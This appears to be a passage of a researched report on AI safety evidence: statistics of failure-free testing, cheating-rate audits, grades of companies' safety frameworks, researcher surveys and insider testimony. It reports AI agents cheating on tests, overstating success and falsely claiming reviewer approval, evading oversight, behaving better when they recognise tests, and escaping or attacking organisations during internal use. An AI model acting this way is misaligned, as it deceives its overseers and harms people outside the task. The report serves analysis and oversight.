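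Nobody has set a tolerance for cheating, so these figures can't show whether a model is safe enough. They also don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions of agents writing software. About 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. In some, agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Zhang's definitions differ from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. A 2% rate would mean 20,000 affected sessions in every million.

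The UK's AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards against deliberate misuse in every model it has tested, although this has become much harder with some newer models.

### What a clean record proves

A test with many failures is easy to interpret. It is harder to know what to conclude when there are none. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

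(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn) when p is small.

A safeguard with a failure rate above about 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing n tests in a row. After n tests without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If the airport screeners had caught all 70 testers, the tests would have shown only that they missed fewer than about 4% of weapons. It takes 300 tests without a failure to support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate, and 3,000 to support 1 in 1,000. A single failure in n tests raises that limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

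Repeating the same test many times can give false confidence. Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios five times. Suppose a model went through 25 scenarios five times each without cheating. Counting the runs as 125 separate tests puts the upper limit on its cheating rate at 2.4%. But if the model behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, there were only 25 separate tests, and the limit is 12%.

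### One failure in a billion hours

It is almost impossible to prove by testing that a system meets aviation's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, because the rule of three requires about three billion hours without a failure. The next table compares a single machine running non-stop with a fleet of 4,800 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One machine | The fleet |
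|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 18 hours |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 2.5 months |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 2 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 208 years |

The fleet could eventually demonstrate quite low rates, but only by carrying passengers before anyone had the evidence.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give the program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, an observer would therefore need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

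They then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its specification says, but the specification may be wrong. For example, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX did roughly what its designers had specified. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. Good working methods probably make software more reliable, but nobody could say by how much.

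Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no available method could establish such extreme reliability before a system went into use. They didn't claim that software could never be that reliable, and much aircraft software has since built up an excellent record. They advised against designs whose safety depends on such reliability. A modestly reliable program with a simple, separate backup is easier to justify than a program that must almost never fail.

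AI developers have an advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They can easily run a short task 30,000 times, and if none of the runs fails, that supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But a new model needs new tests, and an old one may too after significant retraining. And no number of runs can test rare circumstances that are missing from the developers' scenarios.

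### What a pass depends on

The rule of three assumes that tests are random samples of the conditions a safeguard will face, but an attacker searches for an approach that works. Whether a safeguard passes therefore depends heavily on the testers' skill. Gray Swan reports that 1,179 of 4,508 participants in its public competitions broke a model's safeguards at least once. Some of the others may hardly have tried, but a company that picked one participant at random as its tester would most likely have seen its safeguards hold.

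Tests of safeguards also depend on someone noticing the failures. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that had passed. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of all runs on one test and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. The audits covered different models and used different counting methods, so the gap in rates doesn't measure how much more agents cheat now, but it is a good reason to distrust a low rate from a superficial check. If a checker catches only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

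Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for testing it directly. The UK institute found that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on hacking tests, according to a Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (2026). The models did not always admit it when asked, and reading their written reasoning didn't expose every case. Because human and AI judges also make mistakes, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into its tasks and uses software to automatically detect when an agent exploits them.

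The people who run a test may also have an interest in the result. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that the company sells private evaluations to AI developers. This is a milder conflict than Wackenhut's, and publishing results for every model makes favouritism easier to spot.

An AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it, which is a problem that airports don't have. The Y-12 guards needed someone to show them the plans, but a model may be able to tell from the task alone. Developers can also unintentionally train a model to do well specifically on tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect anything more than such training. Gray Swan keeps its test items out of training data by keeping them private, so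 models can't memorise them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. A low cheating rate is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high rate is of danger, although a badly designed test can exaggerate danger too.

Finally, the test has to resemble real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone designed. Studying real sessions, as Zhang did, avoids much of this problem and works well for frequent, minor misbehaviour, but it would provide evidence of a catastrophic failure only after the failure had happened.

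## Gradings of AI companies' published safety plans

Tests can only measure models that already exist. For more capable future models, outsiders have to rely on the companies' stated plans, which most of the leading developers publish in a frontier safety framework. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have graded these plans, and both gave low marks.

### What the companies promised and what the law requires

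At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model. Twelve of the companies have published a framework. Six other signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had not published one when SaferAI graded the frameworks.

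Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile test results into a report on what a new model can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group advises on whether they are good enough. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision.

Several laws now refer to these documents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office, name the people responsible for managing severe risks, and go ahead with a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements.

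The fine is small for these companies. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. It is also unclear what counts as a violation. A company can hardly violate a framework that says it "may consider" pausing instead of promising to pause, so the law may give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. The criteria come mostly from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

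| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
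| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best mark on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The other five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver) scored between 10% and 18%.

A framework can get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means its treatment is exemplary. One criterion is whether the company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI got 50% because it defined a limit for misuse but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

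The next, stricter criterion requires a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company scored above 10% on it.

Companies did worst at committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, where nine of the twelve scored zero and the rest scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company set a demanding, measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. Companies did best at explaining how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

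A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between best practice and the median is widest in governance, where companies could adopt the kind of risk officers and internal audits that banks or airlines use. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

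The 54% is probably somewhat too high. It uses the highest of twelve partly subjective marks on each criterion, so it picks out the cases where the graders were most lenient. Sixteen of the 65 highest marks went to companies outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are less dangerous can more easily make a strict promise. The study discloses that SaferAI helped one of those companies, G42, write its framework.

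### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the written frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected public documents, research and news reports, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

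| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
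| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The point scores are more informative than the overall letter grades, which appear to be rounded down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and full report both state that no company "exceeds C-" in this area. But every table in both documents gives D+ as the highest grade, so D+ is almost certainly correct.

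Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems even at the three leading companies, which did better than the rest mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on tools for detecting bad aims inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Detection can still limit the damage, as when monitoring quickly caught the agent that escaped at OpenAI in September 2026.

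On risk assessment, the reviewers noted that no company had run trials of its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, and that hardly any had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence, the attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before its release.

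### Missing numbers and unknown dangers

A company could raise its score by filling gaps one at a time and still have a badly designed framework. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) examines five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and argues that their basic design is wrong. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone.

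The graders compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The person crossing has to avoid the mines he can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones he can't detect yet. The companies work mostly on the first task. They list foreseeable dangers, test for each, and prepare safeguards, but they don't estimate the total risk that would remain.

The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose a company has cut the risk from every danger on its list to a combined 1 in 10,000. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that it has overlooked a dangerous ability, and a 1 in 20 chance that an overlooked ability leads to catastrophe. The overlooked part adds 1 in 2,000, five times the risk from the list. Halving the risk from the list would then lower the total by only about 8%. (These figures are invented.)

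One example is Anthropic's framework, in which the company wrote that it did not yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them. In the same document, it promised a "compelling case" that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how it could make that case about a danger it did not yet understand well enough. Anthropic has since partly closed this gap with a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which includes two exploratory thresholds for harmful manipulation.

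Collman and colleagues also complain that companies write as if their tests were perfect. Meta described thresholds that "prompt particular measures", but crossing a threshold prompts nothing if the tests fail to detect it. A test result is a lower limit on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

SaferAI's scores support their main factual claims, that companies don't state how much remaining risk they would accept and largely ignore unknown dangers. Some of their other points are out of date. For example, they wrote that protections against misuse fail within days or minutes of a model's release, but testers have since found some newer models much harder to break.

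As a remedy, they propose that companies publish numerical estimates of the risk, including one for unknown dangers. The last would be largely a guess, but they reply that people can criticise and improve a guess more easily than an assumption nobody has stated. They suspect that companies don't publish estimates because an honest one would show that their work is reckless. Companies do have that incentive, but a company that had no idea how to estimate the risk would also publish no number.

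### The comparison with air accidents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a broader complaint on the site If Anyone Builds It. They see nothing at AI companies comparable to the safety work in American aviation, and say the companies' leaders offer "vaguely reassuring platitudes". American aviation has had about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours over the past two decades, and the official report on a single accident can run to nearly 200 pages. In one case, investigators traced an engine failure to a crack in a fan blade that had been through 32,636 flights. They then found that 15 other cracked blades had averaged about 33,000 flights, so airlines learned roughly when such blades become dangerous.

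This contrast has weakened, because OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But it did not let them investigate why its safeguards had failed, whereas an airline cannot stop crash investigators from examining a broken engine.

The comparison with aviation is also a little unfair, because aviation learned from decades of crashes. The two sides don't claim that aviation has found the right level of precaution. In a footnote, they suggest that rules on pilot training and spare fuel may be too strict, since cheaper flights would lead more people to fly instead of driving, and driving is more dangerous. AI companies could immediately copy aviation's habit of investigating small failures thoroughly, which doesn't require a theory of how AI systems work.

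### Weakened promises to pause

A promise to stop is the most important part of a safety framework because it still applies if every safeguard proves inadequate. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned this promise.

Anthropic retreated from its commitments in stages. In 2023 it promised to pause training if it could not make a model safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that the financial commitment had disappeared by March 2025. They particularly regretted this because no other company had made one. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not. It now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. Its policy lists safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and a less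 ambitious set that it will adopt on its own.

OpenAI still says it will halt development if a model reaches its highest threshold without adequate safeguards. But since April 2025 it has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitors', and not increase the overall risk of severe harm. The institute says, in less detail, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitment and that Meta has backslid.

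The companies' main reason is competition. Anthropic argued in an earlier version of its policy that if a rival released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said that in that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Defenders of flexible frameworks add that rigid promises can distort risk assessment, presumably because staff have a motive not to find a bad result if they know it will stop the whole company.

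The competition argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since a criminal who can't use one company's model will use another's. It is much weaker for accidents inside a company, because a rival's recklessness doesn't reduce the harm if the company's own agents escape and attack someone. A company could therefore give up its unilateral pause for those kinds of misuse and keep it for accidents.

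Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the published plans do, at least in the case of OpenAI, whose conditions rule out an increase in overall risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met those conditions.

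Companies have also weakened their wording on matters other than pauses. Between its draft of February 2025 and its final version that August, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places, removed its capability thresholds, and dropped commitments to have outsiders test its safeguards and to alert the police immediately in an emergency. A month before publishing the final version, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision replaced the names of the councils that review its decisions with an unspecified "appropriate governance function". SaferAI found no clear justification for either company's changes, whereas Anthropic explained its 2026 change at length.

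By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would back a pause. They all wanted competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

### The White House Accord

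On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists these as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

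The Accord addresses weaknesses that SaferAI had found when it scored frameworks from all six companies. None got more than 25% for internal audit, and only OpenAI got more than 25% for board oversight of risk. If the companies carry out the Accord well, those scores should rise.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. The reported terms set no limit on risk and don't require anyone to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

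### Precautions that go beyond the plans

Companies have also tightened parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and models used internally. Meta added provisions on loss of control, which helped it rise from sixth to fourth in the institute's index.

Some of the strongest precautions have not come from a clear written rule. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

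OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model is better evidence of caution than a promise would be, because holding a model back is costly in a competitive market. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from OpenAI's framework, which described desirable behaviour for a misaligned model but set no measurable threshold. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested.

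Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and released a successor with safeguards to the public in June. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks by then, although its *Frontier Compliance Framework* did. In 2025, Anthropic had also applied stricter safeguards to a model before it knew whether they were necessary.

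If outsiders cannot predict how cautious a company will be, it may prove more or less careful than they expect. A written commitment is useful because other people can plan around it and object when the company breaks it.

### How much the grades can show

Both sets of graders accept that a company's documents are an imperfect guide to its practice. A company may do more than it publishes, as OpenAI did with Astra, or less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations after committing to share such results. SaferAI also checks mainly whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good, so a company could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any dangerous model to cross.

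Comparing the grades with Gray Swan's cheating tests gives a rough check on them. OpenAI and Anthropic did best on both, and xAI did badly on both. But Google's two tested models had very different cheating rates. The attack on Hugging Face also happened despite OpenAI's top grade for risk assessment a few weeks earlier. Four companies and one incident are far too few to establish how well the grades predict behaviour.

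How high the marks are depends heavily on who is grading. OpenAI did not update its framework between the two assessments, yet SaferAI gave it 33%, a clear fail in most schools, and the institute's reviewers gave it a C+. Both looked at much the same features, because the institute had borrowed SaferAI's indicators for that area. The shared indicators also mean that their broad agreement about which companies are best is not fully independent confirmation.

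The ranking can also depend on the weights. If SaferAI had left out governance, OpenAI would have beaten Anthropic by 33% to 29%. But every company scored below 50% in all four areas, so whatever the weights, an overall score of 50% would require different criteria or more lenient marking.

Some criteria reflect the graders' own opinions. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagreed with the ban for good reasons would lose credit. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire.

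The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to a news list on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Their advocacy doesn't make their grades wrong, and people who worry about a risk often know most about it. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others. SaferAI's method is easier to check because SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

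Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Customers can do this, but attackers can also remove the controls. A company that publishes weights can still write a framework. Meta's covers such releases and requires safeguards to withstand attackers who retrain the model.

Perhaps the fairest objection is that a young field will always score badly against nuclear power or aviation. SaferAI concedes this and calls its criteria aspirational. The field's youth explains a low score for risk analysis, where nobody has good methods yet. It doesn't explain why the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, a role that other industries established long ago and that Anthropic already has. The field's youth also doesn't reduce the danger to the public. Even if it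 may be unreasonable to blame a company for lacking a method that nobody has invented, we can still ask whether it should build the most dangerous models before that method exists.

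## What insiders and experts say

A company's published plan may not show which safeguards its staff have switched on or how closely anyone checks them. Employees can see this, and some have signed letters, testified or talked to reporters. Surveys cover a much wider group, most of whom have no inside knowledge.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey to ask AI researchers about both safety work and human extinction. It invited people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and about 15% of them, or 2,778 people, answered. Seventy percent said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did then.

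Those 70% were about a tenth of everyone invited, so the result describes the field only if the people who didn't answer hold similar views. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions beforehand. The answers are also three years old, and spending on safety has grown since.

The survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes. Each respondent saw one of three versions:

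| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

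Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median in the last row is twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, but the change of wording probably explains most of the gap, which would mean the answers are rough intuitions.

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in a survey that asked AI researchers about extinction risk, and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider extinction a real concern. Both are right, since the survey is decent evidence of what researchers believe but poor evidence of the risk itself.

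Asking more people wouldn't help much, because AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they probably make similar mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is about as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With 1,321 answers and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), that is only about ten.

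Estimates also vary with the group surveyed. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who already think the risk is large are more likely to attend such a meeting.

A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. Only 3% were most worried about existential risk, and it did not make the top ten concerns, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. But it does mean that most researchers don't have extinction in mind when they ask for more safety work.

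In the same survey, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted towards caution after the escapes of 2026, but the questions differ too much to be sure, because a person can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting to slow it down.

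### Surveys about precautions and tolerance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked more directly at what precautions could achieve. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if people carried on as usual, and five if developers and governments adopted "pragmatic mitigations". Those five included weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

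The experts evidently think that practical precautions exist and that nobody is on course to take enough of them. But their probabilities look too high. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but people may also overestimate dangers when they rate a long list of them one at a time. The definition of a catastrophe is also broad. It includes both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, although the deaths would be a hundred times worse if each life is valued at $10 million.

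The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked 111 American national security experts to compare the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. Few other surveys ask so directly about a safety shortfall, although the 61% counts anyone who put the risk exactly at their tolerance, which is not a shortfall. The sample is small, and the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* lists the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, as a partner in the project.

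### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

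The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In an official response quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might one day need to pace AI development and offered to help.

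The letter is good evidence that many people in these companies, including some who run them, think an important precaution is missing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". It does not call for a stop. This cautious wording attracts people who disagree about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while other signatories wrote mainly about giving society time to adapt.

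The signatories were also self-selected, and nobody counted the employees who read the letter and declined to sign. Signing probably took little courage once senior executives had signed. Some of those executives have since used stronger language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

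Outsiders have been harsher. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build its own successors. But criticism from outside the company can't show what safeguards it has.

### Resignations and testimony

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said (quoted in Common Dreams). He added that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers supported his warning. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

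On 5 October, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). Two other former insiders appeared under subpoena: Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June.

Their testimony mixed observations with forecasts, and the observations are the better evidence. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Anthropic had already confirmed part of this in June, when it disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is harder for outsiders to tell whether staff check the code properly, but a company could settle this by publishing how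 often reviewers read a change before accepting it and how many faults they miss.

Kokotajlo said that the industry was unusually likely to think it had solved a safety problem when it had "just applied some duct tape that will fall off later". His example was the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face despite having "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he knows about the incident only from public disclosures, but it still supports his point that a model can pass such tests and then misbehave badly.

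According to Turner, Google's Pentagon contract placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He objected and sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, which two policy executives were still evaluating when Google signed. This is one employee's side of a dispute, and it concerns military use more than loss of control, but it suggests that his objection didn't delay the deal.

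OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. Current and former insiders have been willing to guess:

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | About 33% | AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no period given |
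| Jacob Coxon, formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | Over 50% | Humanity loses control of AI on the current path |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's figure comes from McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026). Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collected Irving's and Williams's figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

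The numbers can't be averaged sensibly, because they refer to different events over different periods. Reporters also seek out people with alarming views, so the table is weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. But all five people have worked at one or more of the same three companies. If unpublished facts were enough to establish how dangerous AI is, their estimates should be closer together.

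The AI staff who gave these estimates have less experience to draw on than NASA's engineers, whose estimate of the shuttle's risk was far more realistic than their managers'. The engineers had seen rockets and engines fail many times, but nobody has comparable experience of AI takeovers. The gap between staff and managers is also much smaller in AI, since Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent overlaps with the lower of these estimates.

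### Safeguards missing inside the companies

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, criticised the precautions companies take with models they use internally. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan said that these models often hadn't gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but didn't name any. He also suspected that the test results companies publish before a release don't reflect how they have already been using the model.

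The companies have confirmed specific cases of this. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its Claude models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests.

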